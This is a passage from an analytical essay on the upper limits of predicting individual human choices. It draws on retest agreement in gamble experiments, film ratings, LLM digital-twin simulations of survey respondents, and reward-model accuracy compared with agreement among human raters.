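An agreement of 68 percent therefore allows a best possible accuracy of 68 to 80 percent. The maximum is 80 percent if Ana favors one option four to one on every question, and 68 percent if she is certain about 36 percent of the questions and chooses at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × ½ = 0.68. Asking every question several more times would help distinguish these cases, because in the second case her answers to 36 percent of the questions would never change.

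With more than two options, the agreement rate, a, is still the lower limit. The upper limit is at most √a, because the most likely option, chosen with probability P, contributes P² to the agreement rate. If agreement is 68 percent, the upper limit is at most 82 percent.

All of this assumes that Ana doesn't remember her first answer. If she does, and repeats it to seem consistent, her agreement will be too high and so will both limits. If she picks the option she didn't pick last time, her agreement will be zero and the formula will have no solution, although anyone who knows her last answer can predict the next one.

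The derivation also assumes that her probabilities stay the same between the two tests. If the sandwich is ham and she gives up meat after the first test, her answers will differ, even though each may have been easy to predict at the time.

What a predictor knows matters most when the predictor is an AI. Suppose Ana always takes soup on cold days and a sandwich on warm ones, and that cold and warm days are equally common and come in random order. Her retest agreement is 50 percent, and so is the best possible accuracy for someone who knows only Ana and the menu. An assistant that also checks the weather will be right every time. Retest agreement therefore limits the accuracy of predictors that know only the person and the question, but not of one that also knows what is different about today.

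### Gambles that come back

Economists have mostly run these tests with gambles, because they can state the prizes and odds exactly and pay people according to one randomly selected choice. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) asked people to choose between two gambles in each of 100 questions, then asked them all the same questions on a separate occasion. They were comparing theories of how people weigh prizes against odds, and for many participants they could not establish that the more elaborate theories were better than standard expected utility theory. In their experiment and several others from the period, between a quarter and a third of people switched when asked the same question again. For a two-way choice, that puts the best possible prediction accuracy between 67 and 85 percent.

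Individuals can switch this often while the group's preference hardly changes. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) examines 91 pairs of gambles that the same people faced twice. It reports that the more popular gamble changed in only 4 pairs, so a forecast that the group would keep its favourite would have been right for the other 87. But in 48 of the 91 pairs, more than 30 percent of people switched. For each of those 48, nobody who knows only the person and the question can expect to predict individual choices correctly more than about 82 percent of the time.

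People may have switched because something about the situation had changed, such as the questions that came just before. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, tested this on 155 people at the University of Warwick. Each person went through the same gambles four times, in an order that was the same for some repeats and different for others. People made the same choice 80.7 percent of the time, and matching the order made no difference. The order of the gambles therefore does not explain the inconsistency, although mood, tiredness and much else could still vary.

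Their results also show that the formula's assumptions hold only roughly. Agreement fell as the repeats moved further apart, perhaps because people remembered recent answers or because their preferences drifted. Agreement also rose as the session went on. People became easier to predict, and their choices increasingly followed simple rules of thumb, but they didn't follow the gambles' average payoffs any more closely.

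Spicer and colleagues based their gambles on a 2001 experiment by John Hey, who repeated a set of choices five times and found 89.8 percent agreement between neighbouring rounds. Comparing only neighbouring rounds probably raises the figure somewhat.

### Switching on purpose

People might also vary their answers deliberately. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students in Los Angeles ten questions, each a choice between two gambles. One gamble was at least as good as the other in every respect in three questions, one was clearly more attractive in another three, and each had its own appeal in the remaining four. The students answered each question three times, far apart and without being told it would repeat, and 90 percent changed their answer to at least one question.

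That figure makes people look more erratic than they were. Someone with an 80 percent chance of choosing their preferred option on each of the four hard questions would answer any one of them the same way three times with a probability of 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52 percent, and all four with a probability of 7 percent. An ideal predictor would be right about this person 80 percent of the time on the hard questions, but the person would count as inconsistent 93 percent of the time.

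The rates for single questions are more informative. Between 39 and 51 percent of students varied their answer to each of the four hard questions, while at most 6 percent did so for any of the other six. When someone gives two different answers in three attempts, two of the three pairs of answers disagree. Average agreement was therefore about 70 percent on the hard questions and 87 percent across all ten.

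| Experiment | Retest agreement | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agranov and Ortoleva, four hard questions | 70% | 70–81% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva, all ten questions | 87% | 87–93% |
| Spicer and colleagues | 81% | 81–89% |
| Hey's 2001 experiment | 90% | 90–95% |

The same 80 students appear in the top two rows, so the difference between those rows comes entirely from the questions. Adding questions with obvious answers would make human choice more predictable. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) works in the other direction, using people's inconsistency to measure how hard two options are to compare. It covers choices among phone plans as well as gambles.

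Agranov and Ortoleva then told the students that seven of the questions would each appear three times in a row. The repeats left no time for preferences to drift or for students to forget their answers, yet 71 percent still answered the same question differently, again almost only on the hard ones. Most of these students said afterwards that they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge. And 29 percent of all students paid about five cents at least once to have a computer toss a coin for them. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that a wish to randomise is the main source of inconsistency in their data.

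Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues dispute this in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025). They accept that some people like to randomise when offered the option, but they attribute ordinary inconsistency to noise in how the brain compares values, which matters most when two options are nearly equally good. The 2015 study had found that closeness in value explained little once the analysis accounted for whether a question was hard or easy. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that the hard pairs were all very close in value and the easy pairs far apart, with nothing in between, so the distinction between hard and easy already captured the effect of closeness.

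In a new experiment with many intermediate pairs of gambles, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues estimated each person's values from 20 choices and used them to predict inconsistency in 37 other choices. People were less consistent the closer they were to indifference. They also stated how they would like to randomise between the gambles, but these mixtures did not match how often they chose each one. In another experiment, 221 participants could pay for a coin toss. They did so only 4.5 percent of the time, and 165 of them never did.

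The reply is convincing for repeats that are far apart and unannounced, which is how most experimenters run them. It does little to weaken the 71 percent figure, because noise alone doesn't explain why people would say they had varied their answers on purpose. So the formula is a fair approximation when repeats are far apart. But when someone knows a question is about to return, their answers to it depend on one another, and a retest then could badly misstate how predictable a single choice is.

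### Rating the same film twice

Predictions of ratings on a scale have a similar limit, which researchers on recommender systems call the magic barrier. In an experiment that Xavier Amatriain and colleagues reported in 2009, people rated the same films on three occasions and often changed their ratings. Even a recommender with a perfect estimate of someone's opinion of each film would still mispredict some of their ratings.

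Suppose each rating is a stable opinion plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. The difference between two ratings of the same film contains two such errors, so its typical size (the root mean square) is σ√2. If Ana's repeated ratings typically differ by 0.8 stars, then σ is 0.8/√2 = 0.57 stars, and no predictor that knows only Ana and the film can have a smaller typical error. Predicting her new rating from her old one gives a typical error of 0.8 stars, compared with 0.57 if her underlying opinion were known. Similarly, when a person chooses between the same two gambles twice, an ideal predictor can be right about the second choice more often than a predictor that repeats the first.

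### Learning one person's probabilities

A real predictor has to estimate Ana's probabilities from a limited number of her choices, whereas an ideal one already has them. Even a correct theory of how she chooses may not help much. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox used the design of Orme and Hey's experiment to simulate people whose way of choosing never changed. Wilcox then fitted the model that had generated the choices to 100 choices by each person, and used it to predict how often that person would choose the safer gamble in 50 new questions with different prizes.

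A predictor using the true probabilities could explain perhaps 60 or 70 percent of the variation between people, but barely 10 percent using probabilities estimated from 100 choices. Counting how often each person had taken the safer gamble before worked much better than fitting the correct model. Wilcox warns that researchers who see such poor predictions may wrongly reject a good theory, or decide that people have no stable attitude to risk.

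An assistant that learned from only a hundred of one person's choices would face the same problem, which is a good reason to start with what other people choose and adjust for the individual. For the same reason, a low score for a personalised model is weak evidence that the person is unpredictable.

### How complete are models of choice?

A model's completeness is the share it captures of the achievable improvement over a simple baseline. The measure comes from *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), by the economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues. Liang notes that several studies have found economic models to be nearly complete for the data in those studies.

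That sounds more impressive than it is, because the lowest achievable error depends on what the data include. In many of these studies, the predictor sees the question but not who is answering. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) describes a neural network of this kind, built on a dataset of over a million choices between gambles. For 1,000 new pairs, it predicted the share of people who would choose each gamble, with a typical error of about 12 percentage points. Suppose it predicted these shares perfectly. If 60 percent of people preferred one gamble, it would still be right about an unknown person only 60 percent of the time, even if everyone would give the same answer on every retest. The model would be fully complete for predicting an unknown person's choice, but it couldn't tell one person from another.

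A model can also score highly because it has enough adjustable parameters to match almost any pattern, including patterns no human has shown. *Theory as data compression* (2026) sets out a companion measure, restrictiveness, which measures how badly a model fits made-up behaviour. A model that fits human behaviour well but made-up behaviour poorly has captured something about people.

The usual completeness score evaluates a model at its best-fitting parameters. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version for theories that assign probabilities to different prediction rules. This score can be lower when a theory puts much of its probability on rules far from the best one. It is closer to measuring how well someone could predict before seeing the data, and Wilcox's simulation suggests that the difference can be large for individuals.

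### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to cover all these experiments with one predictor is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained an existing language model on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text, with more than ten million choices by some 60,000 people. Given the instructions and a participant's choices so far, Centaur assigns probabilities to the next choice. In almost all the experiments, it predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did.

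This compares Centaur with earlier models, so it doesn't show how close Centaur comes to the best possible accuracy. A simple retest can't measure that limit in the many psychology experiments that give feedback after each choice, because participants learn from the feedback and a later trial is not a true repeat of an earlier one.

Critics have focused on another claim, that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism, and adds that the same approach could model data from any domain, including data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that a system could produce the same outputs whether or not it thinks, so matching human outputs isn't evidence of producing them in the same way.

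Both objections are reasonable, but neither is a reason to doubt the predictions. A limit on accuracy applies to every predictor, whether or not it works like a mind. The objections matter more when such a model is used outside the experiments it learned from. If it relies on regularities in how psychologists design experiments, it may do much worse at predicting which pension someone will choose.

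### Simulating a thousand people

Survey answers are easier to retest than behaviour in a learning experiment. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. Each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and views, then completed a long questionnaire and a personality test, and played several games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

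The researchers then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the study) what a person had said and asked it to answer as that person would. The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey that covers people's background and work as well as their opinions. The model never saw the person's answer to the question it was predicting, and the researchers removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

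When asked again two weeks later, participants gave the same answer 79.5 percent of the time. The table compares this retest rate with the scores of several predictors. The baseline is the score for always guessing the sample's most common answer, and the last column shows how much of the gap between the baseline and the retest rate each predictor closes.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by retest agreement | Share of the distance covered |
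|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |

Demographic facts such as age, sex, race and party predicted people's answers almost no better than guessing the most common answer. A simulation built from these facts agreed with the person 61 percent of the time, but it agreed 75 percent of the time with a generic simulation given no information about the person, so it was in effect describing a typical American. A simulation given the interview and the person's other survey answers agreed with the person 73 percent of the time and with the generic simulation 64 percent of the time.

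Much of the gain takes little information. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted four fifths of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Replacing the transcript with a bulleted summary lowered accuracy even less, so the model was mostly using facts rather than a person's manner of speaking. Interviewees directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

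The model in the last row, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, had an advantage because it trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. It also needed the rich information, since it reached only 62.2 percent after the same training with demographics alone.

### What a retest-normalised score means

Headlines usually report the figure in the table's third column. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, researchers calculate it by dividing the simulation's accuracy by the accuracy with which the participant reproduces their own answers. Earlier accounts of the Park study gave a score of 0.83 for simulations based on the interview and 0.86 for those that added survey data. A score of 0.86 means the simulation was 86 percent as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers. Many readers will instead take it to mean that an AI system captures 86 percent of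 what there is to know about a person, or of what anyone could predict.

A model with a normalised score of 100 percent may still have room to improve, because the score divides its accuracy by people's retest agreement, which can be lower than the best possible accuracy. When retest agreement is 79.5 percent, the best possible accuracy for a predictor that knows the person and the question is between 79.5 and about 89 percent. Suppose Ana chooses her preferred option 80 percent of the time on every two-way question. Her retest agreement is 68 percent, but an ideal predictor is right 80 percent of the time, for a normalised score of 118 percent.

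The division also gives credit for correct predictions that take no knowledge of the person. Always giving the most common answer scores 75 percent, so that is the scale's effective baseline. The last column corrects for this by using the completeness formula, with the retest in place of the limit. By that measure, the best prompted simulation covers 67 percent of the distance from the baseline to the retest. If the true limit is 89 percent, it covers only 45 percent of the distance to that limit, and the specially trained model covers 53 percent.

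Dividing a simulation's accuracy by each person's own consistency also produces misleading scores for people who answer carelessly. Someone who tosses a coin on every yes-or-no question agrees with themselves about half the time. Any simulation will match about half their answers, so it will score about 100 percent, even though the coin tosses gave it nothing to learn about the person's views.

The time between test and retest also matters. Park and colleagues compared their two-week retests with the General Social Survey's panels, in which people answer the questions again two years later. Their participants were more consistent than the panels on 108 of 131 questions. A retest after two years would lower the participants' consistency, which is the denominator of the normalised score, and so raise every simulation's score even if the simulation hadn't changed.

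The ratio measures how well a simulation can replace the person's own answers from two weeks earlier. If a researcher lost someone's old questionnaire, a simulation scoring 92 percent would predict that person's answers nearly as well as the lost questionnaire would have. That is useful to know, but it doesn't mean that the simulation captures 92 percent of the person.

Correlations allow a cleaner correction for inconsistency. On questions with ordered answers, participants' two sets of answers correlated at 0.76. If each answer is a stable opinion plus independent error, a perfect measure of the opinion would correlate with a single answer at √0.76 = 0.87. The best simulation reached 0.64, or 0.74 after a standard correction for inconsistency in both the people and the simulation. A corrected correlation of 1 would mean that the simulation measured the stable opinion perfectly, though it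 would still predict individual answers imperfectly.

### Digital twins in 2025 and 2026

Datasets for digital twins, which are simulations of particular people, give a similar picture. The largest public one, Twin-2K-500, has answers to more than 500 questions from each of 2,058 Americans. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), its basic twins are 71.7 percent accurate, which is 87.7 percent of the retest benchmark. They reproduce about half of the behavioural effects that researchers tested, such as people reacting differently to two wordings of the same choice.

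*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports much weaker agreement, with an average correlation of 0.20 between the twins' answers and those of the real people across a large set of studies. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no personal information.

A twin's predictions can be highly accurate and still correlate weakly with people's answers. If nine people in ten answer yes to a question, a twin that always predicts yes is right 90 percent of the time but can't identify who answers no. Correlation across people measures how well the twin captures those differences. Predicting what people generally say may be enough for a pollster, but an assistant meant to serve one person needs to predict how that person differs from others, and the evidence that twins can do this is considerably weaker.

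A model can predict individuals well and still simulate an unrealistic population. Park and colleagues found that simulated people varied less than real ones and that their opinions were too consistent with each other. The simulated people also reacted too strongly to experiments. Across five published studies, the median simulated effect was 8.2 times the real one when the model had only demographics, and 4.9 times when it had the interview and survey data. The simulations ranked the five effects well, so someone using them to compare messages might learn which works best, but would greatly overestimate how well it works.

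*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* adds that existing tests don't establish how many real interviews a twin could replace. A twin may predict most answers correctly and still miss the difference a study is meant to measure.

### Where knowing someone's life story didn't help

The games for money in the Park study are its closest match to the choices in the rest of this literature, because participants' decisions cost them money. They decided, for example, how much of a sum to share with a stranger or pay into a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation that had the full two-hour interview and survey was off by 0.29 on average, so it was no more accurate than the simulation that had only demographics (0.27) or than predicting the sample's average for everyone (0.28).

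People's choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21 on average, so their earlier choices predicted their later ones better than any simulation did. The lowest possible error for someone who knows the person and the game is between 0.105 and 0.21, by the same kind of argument as for retest agreement. People's inconsistency therefore accounts for only part of the simulations' error, and the rest comes from the models and the information they had.

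The specially trained model reduced its error to 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues think the other simulations did poorly because they acted more like calculating money-maximisers than real people do, a tendency that richer information didn't reduce. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values hold up when money or reputation is at stake.

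Records of what people do might fill that gap. Park and colleagues point to earlier work in which a model made accurate, well-calibrated predictions of a person's later behaviour from a log of their everyday computer use, collected with their consent.

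## Preference labels: what limits a reward model's accuracy

Reward models learn from judgments much like those in the gamble experiments, but the judgments usually come from many people whom the model cannot tell apart. The model can therefore mispredict a judgment because people disagree, or because the same person might have answered differently on another day. Identifying who made each judgment helps only with the errors caused by disagreement.

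### Pooled and individual limits

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a question about pensions, a short one (A) and a detailed one (B). Sixty percent of raters always choose A, and the other 40 percent always choose B. A reward model with no information about the rater can predict at most 60 percent of these choices correctly, which it does by scoring A higher. A model that is also given the rater's identity can predict all of them.

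The pooled limit is the best possible accuracy for a predictor given the prompt and the answers but no information about the rater. The individual limit is the best possible accuracy for a predictor also given the rater's usual preferences. Personalisation can raise accuracy by at most the gap between them, which is 40 percentage points in this example.

The same 60–40 split can arise even if raters don't differ. If every rater chooses A on a random 60 percent of occasions, knowing who the rater is doesn't help, and both limits are 60 percent. The table adds a case in between.

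| Raters | Two raters agree | One rater repeats the same choice | Pooled limit | Individual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 52% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Two thirds choose A 80% of the time, one third choose B 80% of the time | 52% | 68% | 60% | 80% |
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 52% | 52% | 60% | 60% |

Measuring agreement between raters doesn't distinguish these groups, because two people picked at random agree 52 percent of the time in each one (0.6² + 0.4²). A standard Bradley-Terry reward model would also learn the same score difference, 0.41, from each group. The most direct way to distinguish them is to ask the same people again.

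Personalisation raises accuracy only for people whose favourite differs from the majority's. If most people prefer A, knowing that someone leans towards A more strongly than others do doesn't change the best guess, which is still A.

Some tests score a reward model against the majority vote of several raters, which raises the limit on its accuracy. If 60 percent of people prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B, a model that always favours A matches the majority of three raters 65 percent of the time and the majority of 101 raters 98 percent of the time. So a model could score 98 percent on such a test while favouring an answer that 40 percent of people reject.

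### How often raters agree

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63 percent for Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites 66 percent for AlpacaFarm and 63 percent for MT-Bench, two other sources of human judgments about chatbot answers.

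The retest formula also works for two different raters, provided they come from the same pool and must choose one of the two options. An agreement rate of 63 percent means the pooled limit is between 63 and 75 percent. The individual limit is at least as high as the pooled one, but the agreement rate doesn't constrain it further.

How often raters agree depends a lot on what they are asked. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair of answers, Wang and colleagues found that raters took opposite sides on 46 percent of pairs when asked which answer was better overall. When asked which was less harmful, the raters all gave the same judgment on 87 percent, perhaps because most of the answers were harmless.

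How often people's judgments conflict also depends on how similar the answers are. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 questions. In the easy set, six language models of very different ability had written the answers, and the students' judgments conflicted for 14.5 percent of pairs. In the hard set, a single model had written all the answers, and the judgments conflicted for 33.2 percent. Training a language model with a reward model is closer to the hard case, because it involves comparing answers from the same model. The limit on accuracy is therefore probably lower during training than on a benchmark that compares strong models with weak ones.

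Feng and colleagues showed each pair in both orders but gave the two orders to different students, so students with firm but different tastes would have produced the same conflicts. Feng and colleagues instead read the conflicts as evidence that people struggle to keep their preferences consistent. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro conflicted less often, in 7 and 25 percent of pairs, but it judged both orders itself, so only its figures measure self-consistency.

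How a study counts ties can change its agreement rate even more. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call them equal. Two people gave the same verdict 44 percent of the time and picked opposite sides only 10 percent of the time. A paper could therefore report human agreement as 44 percent, or as 90 percent if it counted only opposite choices as disagreement.

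### How accurate general reward models are

Wang and colleagues list the scores of about twenty reward models and AI judges on PPE Preference, a benchmark of people's choices between chatbot answers. Most predicted those choices correctly between 57 and 68 percent of the time. The best, the open-weight model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 70.6 percent.

*DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on 891 comparisons, excluding ties, from a chatbot arena, where visitors vote for the better of two answers. A proprietary model predicted the vote for about 75 percent of the pairs and a public one for about 62 percent. Accuracy ranged by subject from 71.5 to 87.5 percent for the proprietary model and from 57.3 to 70.8 percent for the public one. Both did best on mathematics, where one answer is more often simply wrong. At least 13 points of the public model's error were avoidable, since the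 proprietary model avoided them on the same pairs. We don't know how many of the proprietary model's own errors were avoidable, because arena visitors usually write their own prompts, so nobody else judges the same pair and there is no rate of human agreement to compare with.

Scores can be far higher on benchmarks whose pairs have a clear winner. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports 95.3 percent for the best large reward models on the chat portion of RewardBench. The rejected answers in RewardBench often come from a weaker language model, so most people would probably agree on the winner. Developers shouldn't expect similar accuracy when both answers are good.

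### Why a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

A reward model can predict people's judgments 70 percent of the time even if two people agree only 63 percent of the time. Many researchers have assumed that this can't happen on the same data. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) was that agreement between raters approximates an upper limit on a classifier's performance.

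Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, show why an ideal predictor can match a rater's answers more often than another rater does. A comparison between two raters includes the randomness of both, while a comparison between a rater and the predictor includes only the rater's. For the same reason, an ideal predictor can be right about a person more often than that person repeats their own answers.

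Richie and colleagues confirmed this with simulated raters who sorted items into two classes. The chance that a rater put an item in one class depended on a single number, such as a score for how positive a text sounds. Two raters each labelled half of the 1,000 training items and all of the same 100 test items. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.16 between the raters and about 0.35 between the raters and a simple model trained on their labels. If the classes are equally common, these are agreement rates of 58 and 67.5 percent. When raters agree 58 percent of the time, the retest formula limits accuracy to at most 70 percent, so the model was close to the limit even though it agreed with the raters much more often than they agreed with each other.

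Giving the raters different standards increased the model's advantage. If one rater calls a text positive more readily than the other, the model learns a threshold in between, and its labels are closer to each rater's than the raters' labels are to each other. The model did worse when the raters had information it lacked, but a model that always gave the likelier label agreed with the raters less than they agreed with each other in only one of 27 settings. In that setting, the raters were highly consistent, shared a standard and relied heavily on the information the model lacked.

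This happens in real systems as well as in simulations. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found 20 systems, described in six papers, that had outperformed agreement between raters. The mistaken belief that this agreement is a ceiling can also waste money. In 2015, researchers who held it collected a new set of word-similarity ratings, partly because models had already reached the raters' agreement on older sets.

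### Estimating the limit from a few labels per item

If several people label each item, one could estimate the pooled limit directly by averaging, over all items, the share of raters who gave the most common label. This works well with hundreds of raters per item, but most datasets have only a few, which makes the estimate too high. For example, when opinion is evenly divided between two labels, the largest share among three raters averages 75 percent, although the true limit is 50 percent. The estimate for the weekly timetable in the phone study was too high for the same reason, because it relied on only a handful of known Mondays.

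*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) tested how much the result depends on the correction for this problem. The labels concern the emotion a text expresses, not which of two answers someone prefers. The main dataset, GoEmotions, averages 3.4 raters per text. A standard seven-class classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen rater 38.8 percent of the time. Inoshita estimated what share of these errors even an ideal classifier would make.

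The estimates ranged from 38 to 103 percent. The lowest came from the simple tally, after removing disagreement attributed to careless labelling. The highest came from methods that account for disagreement that three raters can miss. If the lowest estimate is right, accuracy could still rise from 61 to about 85 percent. The highest can't be right, because it would mean the classifier is already better than an ideal one.

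Inoshita's only firm claim about the classifier is that at least about a third of its errors are unavoidable. For the seven classes, this would mean that no classifier could be right more than about 87 percent of the time. This is a pooled limit, which applies to a classifier that sees the text and has to match a rater it knows nothing about. A classifier that knew a particular rater tends to read sarcasm as anger might avoid some of these errors.

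Preference datasets often have as few raters per item as GoEmotions, or fewer. A single percentage for how close a reward model is to the human limit is therefore suspect unless it comes with a range.

### Do people agree with themselves?

The available evidence suggests that people are usually more consistent with themselves than with each other. Mozetič and colleagues had raters label some tweets twice, in 13 languages, and also examined four datasets from practical applications. Raters agreed with themselves more than with each other in every dataset except one, which contained many poor-quality Spanish labels. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, their new rating was always within one point of the first, while different people's overall ratings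 correlated only moderately (0.47).

Both studies suggest that some disagreement between raters reflects stable differences, though neither asked which answer people preferred. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use this idea to re-evaluate classifiers for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. They estimate how consistent each rater is, separate stable opinions from noise, and compare the classifier's decisions with the stable opinions. This better indicates how many people would object to those decisions.

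### A retest with people's own questions

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) studies judgments closer to those an assistant needs to predict. It tested whether people prefer answers that draw on what a chatbot remembers about them. The 87 participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts that extracted a profile, their preferences on ten topics, and 100 recent questions. They could edit the result, and they added events from the past month.

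For each question, the researchers retrieved nine relevant memories. One of three language models then wrote an answer with these memories and another without them. For each person, the researchers kept the 15 pairs in which the memories made the biggest difference. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. After the researchers removed poor-quality data, 821 judgments remained, including 148 ties.

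Participants did not reliably prefer answers that used remembered details about them. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memories 38.7 percent of the time and the one without them 41.9 percent of the time. When the model was told to use personal details whenever possible, those figures were 34.6 and 49.3 percent.

Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of their pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer as before in 51 cases (68.0 percent). The rate was 73.9 percent (34 of 46) when they had originally called one answer much better, and 58.6 percent (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better.

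Because the slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on 291 strong ones. The model scores each pair on about a dozen features, such as length, number of headings and whether the answer assumes too much about the person. It learns each feature's weight from people's judgments. It correctly predicted 72.8 percent of the preferences of people whose judgments it had not trained on. Always choosing the answer without memories would have been right 55.0 percent of the time, and existing AI judges and reward models scored between 53 and 60 percent.

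Much of the improvement may come from recognising the style of the language model that wrote the answers. Participants tended to prefer the version without memories when Gemini wrote the answers, and the version with memories when Claude or, by a small margin, GPT wrote them. Based on the published shares, a rule that predicts these preferences from the writer alone would have been right about 64 percent of the time. The reward model is about 9 points more accurate than this rule, which is half its lead over the official baseline.

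### How close is 72.8 percent to the limit?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes the model's 72.8 percent accuracy as approaching the retest rate of 73.9 percent. But the retest rate is the bottom of the range for the individual limit, so the model could still be well below that limit. A retest rate of 73.9 percent puts the limit between 74 and 85 percent, or up to 86 percent if "about the same" counts as a third option. For all 75 pairs, the corresponding range is 68 to 80 percent, or up to 82 percent with the third option.

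Even these ranges are much too narrow, because so few people took the retest. If the 46 strong judgments were independent, the true retest rate could plausibly be between 60 and 84 percent, and the limit between 60 and 91 percent. The judgments came from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Ties also make the retest hard to interpret. The reward model only had to predict which answer someone strongly preferred, so a tie was never the right prediction. In the retest, however, a participant who moved from "much better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. The paper doesn't report how many of the 12 changed judgments involved a tie. If half did, people who picked a side both times picked the same side in 34 of 40 cases, or 85 percent, and the limit for such choices would be between 85 and 92 percent.

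The researchers also sorted the pairs by how strongly people had felt the first time. Some of the strong feelings were probably passing moods, so second answers to those pairs would tend to be weaker. The retest formula assumes that the pairs weren't sorted by either answer, which is another reason to treat its result as a rough guide.

The reward model was correct on 83.7 percent of the half of pairs where it was most confident, which implies only 62 percent on the other half. On the most confident quarter, it was correct 88.8 percent of the time. So people's strong preferences are quite predictable for some pairs. We can't tell from the data whether the model did worse on the others because people were wavering or because it lacked the right information.

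The model also had less information than the individual limit allows. It had each person's memories but none of that person's earlier judgments, so it had to give headings, length and personal details the same weight for everyone. It would repeatedly mispredict the choices of someone who dislikes headings, however consistent that person was.

### What personalised reward models have gained so far

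Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tried to learn such individual differences. Their method splits each person's reward function into a part that everyone shares and a part specific to that person. Removing the personal part shows how much it contributes.

The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets record who made each judgment. PRISM covers 1,500 people in 75 countries and focuses on questions about values, while Community Alignment covers 15,000 people in five countries. A standard reward model was right 59.0 percent of the time on PRISM and 63.6 percent on Community Alignment. Learning the shared part from each dataset raised accuracy to 63.3 and 70.5 percent, respectively. In repeated tests on Community Alignment, adding the personal parts changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, which is indistinguishable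 from zero.

More data per person didn't help, even for people with over 200 comparisons. For new users with only five comparisons, adding a personal component lowered accuracy by 1.2 points because the method treated noise as personal taste. The same problem arose in Wilcox's simulations of gamblers, where a hundred choices were too few to estimate one person's probabilities accurately.

Eldagla and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that people have the same preferences. When they planted two groups with opposite tastes in PRISM's data, their method found the groups, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. Differences that large and simple are therefore probably absent from the real data, at least in a form the method could use. Weaker differences could remain, and so could differences that the underlying reward model doesn't represent, since its makers trained it to recognise generally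 good answers. The test measured only accuracy, so it would also have missed people who share the majority's favourites but feel more or less strongly about them.

The same paper gives an example of how a limit can expose a mistake. An earlier personalised method, LoRe, appeared to be about 98 percent accurate. Its published code had formatted chosen answers as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could tell them apart by the brackets alone. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, accuracy fell to about 59 percent. By the retest formula, true accuracy of 98 percent is possible only if people repeat at least 96 percent of their judgments. Retests of gambles, surveys and chatbot answers don't suggest that people are this consistent about close choices.

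Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, removed human inconsistency from the test. They started from 2,830 people's questions, each with a list of what that person wanted from an answer. A language model then wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them. Human checkers rated both as accurate and helpful, but for meeting the person's criteria they gave the first kind an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

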